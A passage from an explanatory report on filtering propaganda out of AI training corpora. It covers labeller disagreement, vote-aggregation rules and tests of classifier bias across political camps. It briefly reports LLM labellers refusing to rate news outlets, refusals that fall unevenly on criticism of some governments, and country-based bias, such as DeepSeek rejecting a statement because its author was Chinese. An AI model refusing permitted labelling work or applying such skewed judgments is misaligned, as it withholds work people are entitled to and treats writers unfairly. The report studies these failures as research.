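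GDI proposed the list for live search, but its own small test did not show that excluding sites makes a chatbot less likely to agree with false claims. The list would also stop being dynamic if it were used to filter a training corpus, because the developer would have to apply the version available before training. The model would still have been trained on a site that investigators exposed a month later. GDI says that citing a hostile state's site is not necessarily a problem if the answer names the source and adds context.

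Any list of outlets also misses copies on other sites. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news domains, so a developer who wants to find the rest has to label individual documents.

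## Collecting labels from people who disagree

A classifier learns to copy the judgments of the people who labelled its examples, so choosing the labellers means choosing who decides what counts as propaganda. Language models are much cheaper than human labellers. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one crowd worker would cost $130 to sort 1,000 posts about the American election into five categories, while each of six language models did it for between 5 cents and $9. But a developer still needs human labels to check the model's, and human labellers disagree with each other.

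### How kappa works

Suppose two people read the same 100 articles and each flags 10 as propaganda, but only 5 articles are on both lists. They agree on 90% of the articles: the 5 that both flagged and the 85 that neither did. Even if they had each flagged 10 articles at random, they would have agreed on about 82%, because both would have left most articles unflagged.

Kappa subtracts this chance agreement. If *p*ₒ is the agreement observed and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

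κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most for rare categories, and propaganda is likely to be rare in a web crawl. When Wang and colleagues had crowd workers label the election posts, pairs of workers agreed about satire 92% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.16. Workers seldom used the label, so most of their agreement was on posts that neither worker had labeled as satire.

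Researchers also use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for any number of labellers, and gamma, which accounts for whether people marked the same stretch of text. Scores on different measures aren't strictly comparable.

### Agreement on techniques, intent and stance

For *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues hired professional annotators to mark propaganda techniques in 451 articles. Two pairs of annotators split the articles, and the members of each pair worked independently. Their agreement, measured by gamma, was only 0.24 for one pair and 0.28 for the other. Each pair then discussed its disagreements with a third person and settled on a final version. They kept 53% of the phrases that only one annotator had marked. Much of the disagreement therefore came from one annotator missing a phrase, which a second annotator can catch.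 The work took 395 hours, or nearly an hour per article.

Disagreement about intent is harder to fix. *Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of labels for tweets about the war in Ukraine. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.59 for a list of techniques but 0.31 for a list of intents, such as shifting blame. The annotators often disagreed because several intents were plausible at once, which clearer instructions can't change.

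Annotators' agreement on a document's political stance depends heavily on the subject. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, two annotators judged whether 200 documents from a training corpus supported or opposed various policies. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. A developer should therefore measure agreement separately for each subject it filters.

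*When Agents Persuade* reports the highest overall agreement, a kappa of 0.85 between two people who judged whether each of 200 whole articles was propaganda. Agreement this high probably means the sample contained few borderline cases.

A low kappa doesn't prove that a label is political. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.57 when people in English-speaking countries sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. It was only 0.33 for whether a tweet was a scam, which few people would call an ideological question.

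### Agreement that comes from the instructions

Labellers can also agree because somebody has already decided for them what counts as propaganda. For *HQP*, Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers label 30,000 tweets about the war in Ukraine, and they report a kappa of 0.71. They rewrote the instructions three times, until workers in a trial agreed well enough. They also discarded a batch of labels if a worker departed too often from the researchers' answers or if the two workers' kappa was 0.4 or lower.

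The instructions began with the Institute for Propaganda Analysis's broad definition, under which any opinion deliberately designed to influence others is propaganda. They then specified that pro-Russian slogans and misinformation favouring the Russian government count. One tweet called in capital letters for closing the sky over Ukraine and expelling Russia from the UN Security Council. It plainly meets the Institute's definition, but its final label is "not propaganda". That may be sensible in a dataset about Russian propaganda, but a developer who trained a general propaganda filter on these labels would get a filter for one side's propaganda, despite the reassuring kappa.

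*The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues, 2024) describes a project on the war in Gaza that collected 15,000 popular Facebook posts in five languages and removed the account names. Six teams, with 51 members in all, each wrote their own instructions and labelled posts as propaganda, not propaganda, unclear or not applicable.

| Team | Kappa among its own members | Kappa with other teams |
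|---|---|---|
| NLPColab | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Sina | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| The CyberEquity Lab | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Bias Bluff Busters | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Sahara Pioneers | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Narrative Navigators | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The two teams whose members agreed most with each other agreed with outsiders no better than the other teams did. A developer that hired only NLPColab would have seen a kappa of 0.70 and might have concluded that propaganda is fairly easy to recognise. The teams differed in both their members and their instructions, so the numbers don't show which mattered more.

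The more teams called a post biased against Palestinians, the more teams called it propaganda, with a correlation of 0.74. For bias against Israel, there was almost no correlation (−0.07). The anti-Palestinian posts in the sample may have been cruder, or the labellers, about half of whom were native Arabic speakers, may have seen propaganda more readily in posts against Palestinians. Either way, a classifier trained on the labels would learn the pattern.

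### Experts and crowds

Trained labellers tend to flag less than untrained ones. In *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022), Spinde, Plank and colleagues gave eight trained annotators 1,700 news sentences that crowd workers had already labelled for bias. The trained annotators called 44% of the sentences biased, compared with the crowd's 60%, and agreed with each other more (an alpha of 0.39 against 0.21). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites an older finding that amateurs also label more text as hate speech than experts do, even after both receive training. A developer that uses crowd workers to save money should probably expect its filter to remove more text.

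The "experts" were master's students with at least six months of experience. They met weekly at first to discuss their labels, which may explain some of their extra agreement. Spinde and colleagues trained them to set their politics aside, but admit they can't guarantee neutrality.

### How politics and country shift the labels

For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), the Stanford psychologists Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers the same American television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Both groups thought the reports were biased against their own side. The pattern is still easy to find. In a survey cited in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 9% thought it leaned left.

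Da San Martino and colleagues used professional labellers because ordinary labellers in their early trials were unlikely to recognise propaganda that matched their own beliefs. The researchers give no figures for this.

Party names can also affect how coders label a text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration and attached party names at random. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration if they thought the Greens had written it. Names of mainstream parties had no such effect. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) found in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* that language models also use party names as a cue.

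A much larger experiment found smaller effects of the labellers' own ideology. In *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) asked 2,000 people in the Netherlands and 2,000 in the United States to judge a party's position from sentences about it. People of all political views usually got explicit sentences right, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult". When the sentence was vague, such as "Republicans say many immigrants are crossing our borders", people's distance from the party shifted their answers by about 10 percentage points at most, and not in a consistent direction.

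Replacing the party's name with "X" didn't reduce the effect of ideology, but in an exploratory analysis it raised correct answers on vague sentences by about 15 points. Hiding an outlet's name from labellers therefore seems worthwhile, but only if the definition doesn't depend on who published the text. Hiding the name won't produce consensus. In *Exposing propaganda* (2024), six people labelled articles without knowing the source, and they agreed less about the alternative press than about the regular press. A filter would make most of its decisions about texts from the alternative press.

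Wang and colleagues also found mostly small effects of ideology. Workers further to the right were somewhat more likely to label election posts as hate speech and slightly less likely to label them as speculation. But only 3 of the 34 workers were Republicans, too few to represent the party.

The best-known evidence on how labellers' identity affects their labels comes from research on toxicity and hate speech. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that Americans who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. In the 2024 CREHate study, people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts. The majority label was the same in all five countries for only 56% of the posts.

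The effects in these studies probably run in the same direction for propaganda but differ in size. Labellers are likely to be more lenient towards their own side in both tasks. But a hateful post usually targets an identifiable group, whose members have a good claim to be heard first. War propaganda can have victims on several sides, and each side might call the others' complaints propaganda. The articles are also longer than the posts in these studies, which gives readers more evidence and more to argue about.

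### Five rules for one split vote

Better instructions can remove some disagreement. Van der Velden and colleagues treat this disagreement as error and distinguish it from "valid disagreement", where a text supports more than one reasonable reading. A developer still has to decide how to handle the disagreement that remains.

Suppose nine people label a commentary that accuses Western governments of hypocrisy over the war in Ukraine. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) discusses a similar case, in which anti-Western criticism could be propaganda or ordinary debate. Six of the nine support their government's aid to Ukraine, and five of them flag the commentary as propaganda. The other three oppose the aid, and none of them flags it.

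| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5 of 9 | Flag |
| Expert override | One expert rereads the text | Depends on the expert |
| Jury with six members from each camp | About 5 of 12 | Keep |
| Agreement across camps | The lower of 83% and 0% | Keep |
| Whole distribution | 56% overall | No decision yet |

**Majority vote** is the usual method, and it works well when labellers make random mistakes. Here, though, the result depends on whom the developer hired. With three supporters of the aid and six opponents, the same opinions would have produced two or three flags out of nine. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in a well-known hate speech dataset was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Labellers drew that line in different places, and a majority vote discards the less popular view of where it belongs.

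A developer can let an expert overrule the other labelers. The expert may have useful knowledge, such as that the commentary copies a Russian government script or that its author has made the same criticism for thirty years. The developer can also require the expert to write down the reason for the decision. But the expert has political views too, and the developer can't measure disagreement with only one judge.

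In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning" for judging toxic comments. Their model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new text. The developer specifies the makeup of the jury, and the model simulates many juries with that makeup and reports the typical verdict. When moderators and other practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the verdicts changed. The method's main advantage is that it makes the political choice explicit. It doesn't make the choice easier, since a jury of nine supporters of the aid and three opponents would flag the commentary after all.

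**Agreement across camps.** *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses a "bridging" score, min(*p*A, *p*B), where *p*A and *p*B are the shares of each camp that agree. The commentary scores zero because everyone in one camp opposes flagging it. Whether it stays in the corpus depends on which decision requires agreement. It would be removed if documents needed both camps' approval to stay.

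**The whole distribution.** A developer can also train the classifier on the share of labellers who flagged each document. If *q* is that share and *s* is the classifier's score, training minimises

−[*q* log *s* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *s*)]

which is lowest when *s* = *q*. The target for the commentary is 0.56. A majority label would set *q* to 1 and treat five votes as if they were nine. Most training software already allows this change, according to Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*. Sirotkina goes further with a classifier, trained on 5,575 Americans' ratings of political images, that predicts which groups will view an image more favourably than others. A propaganda classifier could similarly report 83% for one camp and 0% for the other.

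Keeping the full distribution of labels only postpones the decision, because somebody must still choose a threshold. But that person can see that the commentary divides two camps, which a single label hides. Among the rules that do produce a decision, requiring agreement across camps has the most in its favor when nobody can see what is removed. It will miss a lot of propaganda, but it gives each camp less reason to suspect the other of using the filter against it.

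### What Community Notes shows about agreement across camps

The largest trial of this rule is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. At first a majority decided whether a note was helpful, but in March 2022 the company began to require support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

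Raters don't have to state their politics. X's published method infers their positions from past ratings, using a model of the form

rating ≈ μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* usually is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line that runs roughly from political left to right. If a conservative likes a conservative note, the last term accounts for it. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal to people regardless of their position, and X generally shows a note only if *i*ₙ is high enough.

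The rule works slowly. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, cites a campaign group's finding that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. A propaganda filter built this way would presumably also miss most propaganda on the most divisive subjects.

A single left-right scale may also describe disagreement poorly. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) found a second division among raters, largely independent of left and right, that seems to reflect trust in institutions. The algorithm can treat a note that appeals to people who trust institutions, on both left and right, as one with weak general appeal. The smallest language communities lose notes because they have too few raters to reach agreement. A developer filtering 34 languages would have the same problem.

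The rule also protects only the camps that take part. Democrats and Republicans might agree to flag an article that many Indians or South Africans consider fair criticism of American foreign policy. Balancing the two parties is therefore a narrow approach for a model with users all over the world.

### Politically balanced crowds

Crowds can rate both individual documents and whole outlets. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans both trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan or fake news sites, although the gap was smaller among Republicans. When the researchers gave both parties equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated with those of professional fact-checkers at about 0.90.

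This is strong evidence that ordinary people can separate very bad sites from ordinary ones, and a balanced crowd is harder to accuse of partisanship than a company's staff. But people also distrust outlets they have never heard of, so a good regional newspaper would lose points for being small, and most Americans couldn't usefully rate Meduza. Whether people trust a source is also a separate question from whether it publishes propaganda. A crowd might rightly trust a state agency's flood report and wrongly trust its own government's broadcaster in wartime.

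### Wikipedia's source list

Editors of the English Wikipedia keep a public list of frequently discussed sources and class most of them as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. Editors should normally not cite "deprecated" sources, which include the *Daily Mail*, RT and Sputnik. Anybody can join the debate about a source, and readers can look up the debate years later, which is more openness than most companies offer. An editor who closes a debate is supposed to weigh the arguments under Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. Editors can reverse a rating when an outlet changes.

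Critics say the list leans left. By 2025 it classed CNN and MSNBC as generally reliable but Fox News as generally unreliable on politics. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia and now one of its best-known critics, has called for an end to source blacklists. Defenders point out that editors have also deprecated Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site, and that the three networks may differ in accuracy. As with a gap in NewsGuard's scores, the ratings alone can't show whether the difference comes from the raters' bias or the outlets' accuracy.

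A stronger objection is that the participants are volunteers with time for long arguments about sources, and nobody selected them to represent readers. Editors also wrote the list for choosing citations in an encyclopedia. An outlet that is unfit to support a factual claim can still be useful for teaching a model what the outlet's readers believe. A developer would do better to read the debates for evidence than to use the list as a blocklist.

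### Citizens' panels

AI developers have begun to consult the public about how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The organisers used Polis, software that groups people by how they vote, and favoured rules that had support across the groups. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, and the company trained an experimental model on the public version. In 2025 OpenAI compared its specification for its models with the views of about 1,000 people from different countries. Neither exercise covered what to remove from a training corpus.

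A panel couldn't label millions of documents, but it could settle the few questions that matter most in a definition, such as whether the rule covers the panel's own government. Drafters who word those questions vaguely to win agreement may not get it. In four sets of Polis votes, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* found no sign that vaguer statements won more support across opposing groups.

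The company still decides whom to invite, what to ask and whether to follow the panel's answer, so a panel adds little legitimacy unless the company agrees in advance to be bound by that answer. Choosing the members is harder, because a panel of Americans, however carefully balanced, would be judging other countries' newspapers. A fairer panel would need members from the countries whose press the filter removes, including some who read that press and agree with it.

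## Testing the classifier across political camps and cultures

A classifier will make mistakes even if the developer chooses its labellers carefully, and those mistakes may fall mostly on one side. Suppose a corpus holds 10 million harmless documents from each of two political camps. If the classifier's false positive rate is 1% for one camp and 3% for the other, the first camp loses 100,000 harmless documents and the second loses 300,000. A developer who tested only the corpus as a whole would find a false positive rate of 2%, which is accurate but doesn't show the difference between the camps.

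The camps might be state outlets and the exile press for Russian text, or the government's supporters and its critics for Turkish text, rather than left and right. Recall can also differ between camps, so that one side's propaganda stays in the corpus more often than the other's.

### A classifier that misses more of the left

The best measurement of such a gap in training data concerns political lean rather than propaganda. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Tanise Ceron and colleagues used two mid-sized language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, to label large random samples of open training data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When only one model labeled a text as left- or right-leaning, they used that label, and when the models gave opposite leans, they used Gemma's.

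| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3 preference data (after pretraining) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| Olmo 3 example answers (after pretraining) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |

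The classifier found the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in small datasets that developers use after pretraining. In the text a corpus filter would act on, it found between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

The researchers tested the classifier on 2,923 human-labelled American news articles. Its recall was 0.59 for left-leaning articles and 0.75 for right-leaning ones. It classified most of the left-leaning articles it missed as neutral, so the corpora may contain more left-leaning text than the table shows.

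The ratios may also be wrong in the other direction. The classifier assigned a political lean to about 14% of the neutral news articles in the test. It did so for only 6% of all documents in Dolma 3, so ordinary web text must be easier to classify, but false alarms could still make up a good part of that 6%. Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 well-known outlets and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. They call this check independent of the classifier, but they counted only documents to which the classifier had already assigned a lean, and 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning to begin with.

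The instruction also defines left and right by the views of American Democrats and Republicans, and it has the models look for "death tax" on the right and "estate tax" on the left. The models could easily classify a British Conservative who defends public health care as left-leaning.

### What the gap would do to a filtered corpus

Ceron and colleagues did not propose deleting anything. But a propaganda classifier could have a similar gap in recall, so it is worth working out the consequences. If a corpus contains *L* slanted documents from the left and *R* from the right, and the classifier's recall is *r*L and *r*R, the ratio that remains after removal is

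*L*(1 − *r*L) / *R*(1 − *r*R)

At the recall measured in the news test, the filter would remove 590 of 1,000 left-leaning documents and 750 of 1,000 right-leaning ones. A balanced corpus would then have 1.64 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one (410 to 250). A corpus that started at Dolma 3's ratio of 1.77 would end at about 2.9, with most of the partisan text on both sides removed.

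A smaller gap in recall can leave the remaining propaganda less balanced. On 145 web documents, recall was 0.81 for the left and 0.89 for the right, a gap half the size of the one on news. But if each side started with 1,000 propaganda documents, the filter would leave 190 from the left and 110 from the right, a ratio of 1.73. The balance depends on the share of each side's documents that the classifier misses, here 19% and 11%. The web sample is small enough that chance could explain its gap, but chance does not explain the gap in the news sample.

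### What the correlation of 0.88 does not prove

Ceron and colleagues also compared the policy positions in the training data with those in the models' answers. For eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, they had a language model count the documents that supported a policy (*S*) and those that opposed it (*O*), and computed (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*). They then asked models trained on those data to respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 versions of each prompt and sampling every answer 30 times.

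The two sets of stances correlated at 0.88 on average across seven pairs of model and dataset. Six of the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.96. The seventh, for the model Pythia and its corpus, the Pile, was only 0.66 and not statistically significant.

Ceron and colleagues say plainly that their results don't prove that removing left-leaning text would move a model to the right, since they changed no corpus and each correlation rests on only eight issues. The corpora also resemble one another so closely that a model would match one it had never been trained on. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997. Falcon correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, the corpus it was trained on, so it must correlate at roughly 0.84 or more with the Pile. Prevailing opinion among people who write in English online could account for much of the match between models and corpora.

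The finding does fit Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state articles, but neither study measured what a removal would change.

### The same text under different models

Many developers will use a large language model to label the examples, so the choice of model matters. Models have done fairly well at judging political lean. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared five models' partisanship scores for 250 American television segments with people's scores. The scores from three proprietary models explained 82% to 84% of the variation in the human scores, and those from two open models explained about 75%. But American television is an easy case, and a single figure for all segments doesn't show whether the errors favoured one side.

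When models judged the credibility of news outlets, their errors did show a political skew. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. But all three were substantially more likely to wrongly call an outlet unreliable if it leaned right than if it was left-leaning or centrist. These ratings counted as wrong because they differed from those of NewsGuard, which conservatives already accuse of favouring the left. A developer who replaced NewsGuard's ratings with one of these models would therefore give conservatives more grounds for complaint.

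Yang and Menczer found that larger models declined to rate outlets more often, while smaller ones made more errors. If a labeller refuses mainly when a text criticises certain governments, its refusals are another source of uneven error, and a developer has to count them by camp. Refusal patterns depend on the model. Osmonbekov reports that in the Oversight Board's test of requests for political criticism, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, whichever country the request concerned.

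There is much less evidence on propaganda itself. *When Agents Persuade* describes one detector applied to articles that three language models had written under instructions not to produce propaganda. The detector flagged none of GPT-4o's articles, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral 3's. GPT-4o's articles contained 1.2 propaganda techniques on average and the other two models' contained 2.6, so the detector was probably reacting to a more heated style. Some of the flags may have been right, since three people who checked Llama's articles mostly agreed with the detector. Either way, a false positive rate measured on one group of writers is a poor guide to the rate for another. A developer who tested a classifier on news agency copy could badly misjudge its effect on the opposition press.

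### What hate speech tests add

Researchers have tested hate speech classifiers far more thoroughly than propaganda classifiers. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 1.3 million English sentences from templates and the names of 125 groups, then ran them through seven systems. For identical hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 on Mistral's.

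The scores somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because each tool has its own threshold for flagging a sentence. OpenAI's appeared to be about 0.40 and Mistral's about 0.63. But the scores also differed widely on plainly friendly sentences. Mistral's tool gave an average of 0.957 to positive statements about members of the alt-right, an American far-right movement, while GPT-4o gave them zero. Mistral's tool apparently treated the group's name as evidence of hate. A propaganda classifier with the same flaw would flag any article that mentioned the Kremlin, even one that refuted the Kremlin's claims.

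A classifier's verdict can depend as much on the speaker as on the target. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added hints about the speaker's ethnicity to texts and found that models changed some of their verdicts, more often for some ethnicities than for others. Larger models changed their verdicts less often. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, argue that safety training on its own is the wrong explanation for differences between models, and that researchers should look at the censorship in a model as its developer deploys it. That is a reason to test the exact version of the model that will label the corpus.

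Researchers can use the same method to test propaganda classifiers, because if they change only the name in a text, they can be sure that the name caused any change in the classifier's output. None of these numbers applies to propaganda, though, because a template sentence has a dozen words and one named group, while a news article gives a classifier much more information.

### Country of origin

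The evidence does not consistently show that American models are biased towards America and Chinese models towards China, so a developer cannot assume that using one of each will cancel out their biases.

In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios about violations of international law, such as an attack on a hospital, and made two versions of each by swapping the two countries' roles. They asked seven models from the United States, Europe and China to classify the act, rate its severity and defend each side. A judge model scored from 0 to 15 how differently each model treated the two versions.

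Any two long answers differ a little, so the researchers included control pairs of fictional countries and of countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany. All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Both Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved, but MiniMax, which is also Chinese, was not. In 22% of its conflict pairs, the less even-handed Qwen model rejected the scenario's premise for one country but accepted it for the other.

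Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. When they hid the author, average agreement was above 90% whichever model had written the statements. When they attributed the same statements to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models and fell most for DeepSeek, another Chinese model. On international politics, DeepSeek's agreement dropped by 24 percentage points and that of xAI's Grok 2 by 14.

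DeepSeek gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. Agreement is not a propaganda label, but a labeller that reasoned this way might treat Chinese dissidents as suspect for departing from their government's line, even though theirs is the writing that a filter against state propaganda should be most careful to keep.

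Kamińska and Klynina compared Lapa with related models and found that the training text, its languages and the question format also mattered more than the community a model was nominally made for.

### Prompt language, personas and party names

Most research on prompt language concerns what models write, not how they label text. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found Chinese propaganda in one of DeepSeek-R1's 1,200 English answers and in two of o3-mini-high's, an OpenAI model. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's rate was about 1.5 times that of o3-mini-high, so an English-only test would have found almost no difference between them. A developer can easily test whether the same models also label text differently in Chinese by giving the labeller the same documents with instructions in each language.

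Developers often begin a labelling instruction by assigning the model a role, such as "you are an expert political analyst". In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) studied how giving the role a political leaning affects moderation. They gave six models short descriptions of invented people, had the models answer a political questionnaire in each role, and used the most politically extreme roles in a hate speech task. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

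| Assigned role | Accuracy | Recall | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 73.8% | 31.5% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 83.5% | 36.7% |

Accuracy differs by one point but recall by almost ten, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the role made no difference. On hateful posts about political groups, the models also tended to downplay attacks on opponents of the side they were role-playing.

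Telling a model to be fair doesn't reliably remove the bias that comes with a role. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) covers disputes between countries, and one of its tests has models play a Chinese patriot and answer in French. In that test, GPT-4o mini sided with China against Britain every time, even after an instruction meant to remove bias. With the same instruction, Llama 4 Maverick's rate of siding with China fell only from 84% to 74%.

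Attaching a party name to a statement can affect how it is labelled, much as assigning its author a role does. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's 200 statements to four language models, even the mainstream parties' names changed the models' labels, though they had not swayed human coders. The far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17 percentage points more likely. By the same estimation method, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 46 points for the models and 22 for people. Developers therefore have more reason to hide party names from a model than from a human labeller.

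### Which kind of equality to demand

Before testing for fairness, a developer has to decide what should be equal across camps. This is difficult because camps probably produce different amounts of propaganda. Suppose camps A and B each have 100,000 documents in the corpus, and propaganda makes up 10% of A's documents and 1% of B's. The classifier has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1% for both camps.

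| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in the corpus | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Propaganda removed | 7,000 | 700 |
| Harmless documents removed | 900 | 990 |
| Precision | 89% | 41% |
| Share of all documents removed | 7.9% | 1.7% |

Both camps have a grievance. A loses nearly five times as many documents, while most of the documents that B loses were harmless. No adjustment can satisfy both, because precision depends on prevalence:

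precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and *p* is prevalence. If *p* differs between camps and the classifier makes any false positives, equal *r* and *f* must produce unequal precision.

Removing the same number of documents from each camp would be the worst choice. B published only 1,000 pieces of propaganda, so removing 7,900 of its documents would mean removing at least 6,900 harmless ones. The developer could instead leave most of A's propaganda in the corpus, but then a camp could protect its propaganda by producing more of it. Still, removal totals are the only figure that outsiders can check without trusting anyone's labels, so a large difference between camps should prompt an investigation.

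Equal false positive rates across camps matter most. The writer of an honest article can't control how much propaganda others in the same camp publish, so the article shouldn't face a higher risk of removal because of it. Equal recall comes next, since otherwise the filter lets through more of one side's propaganda. A developer can accept unequal precision and unequal removal totals if they result from a real difference in the prevalence of propaganda between camps.

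Measuring false positives requires deciding which documents are harmless, and the camps disagree about that. The developer can measure false positives only on documents that labellers from both camps call harmless, and recall only on documents that both call propaganda. These will be the easier cases, so the developer should also report how often the classifier flags disputed documents from each camp, without calling those flags right or wrong.

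If the false positive rates are unequal, adding harmless articles from the camp with the higher rate to the training examples is a better first remedy than setting a separate threshold for each camp. Separate thresholds would equalize the rates, but the classifier would then treat the same text differently depending on who wrote it. The developer would also need a second classifier to assign every document to a camp, and Ceron and colleagues' results show how unevenly such a classifier can work.

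### A test to run before removing anything

The developer should test both the small classifier that will score the corpus and the large model or people who labelled its training examples. The tests below start with the one that needs the fewest resources.

In a matched-pair test, evaluators take 1,000 articles and make a second version of each with the countries or parties swapped. Suppose the classifier flags one version but not the other in 52 pairs. If the names made no difference, those flags should split about evenly between the original and swapped versions. A split as uneven as 40 to 12 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

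Abboud and colleagues' controls are worth copying. They used invented place names and future dates, because swapping the countries in a report of a real war makes it false, and a model may react to the falsehood. They also reworded the opening sentence without changing the countries. Without that comparison, a developer could mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias. Swapping countries in conflict raised their unevenness score by 1.24 points more than rewording did.

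Swapping names in a test document shows only whether the names affect the classifier's score. OpenAI's quality filter for GPT-3 gave lower scores to school newspapers from poorer areas, though no names caused the difference, so the developer also needs to test the classifier on real documents.

Labellers from each camp read a random sample from both camps' press, with the outlets' names hidden if the definition allows it. The sample has to be fairly large. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of one camp's harmless documents and 3% of the other's, a sample of 200 harmless documents per camp would produce about two flags against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 per camp, it would produce about 10 against 30, which is very probably not due to chance.

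Language models assigned partisan roles are a poor substitute for these labellers, because Civelli and colleagues' experiment does not show that a model in a conservative role labels as real conservatives do. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt used a better method in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*. They compared three models' ratings of 47 outlets with ratings from experts and from survey respondents in different political camps.

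**Error rates by language.** Translating one set of documents into every language shows whether language alone changes the classifier's verdict. Translations miss local idiom, so the developer should also include documents originally written in each language. A test with a thousand harmless documents from each of two camps in 34 languages requires at least two people to read each of the 68,000 documents. If the developer can't afford this test for a language, it should leave political text in that language unfiltered.

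The developer runs a second classifier on the same samples, using another company's model, preferably from a different country. People then read the documents on which the two classifiers disagree. If most of those documents come from one camp, at least one of the classifiers is treating that camp differently. Agreement between the classifiers is weaker evidence, as it was for models rating news outlets. In Germani and Spitale's study, four models agreed closely on almost every subject, but not on Taiwan.

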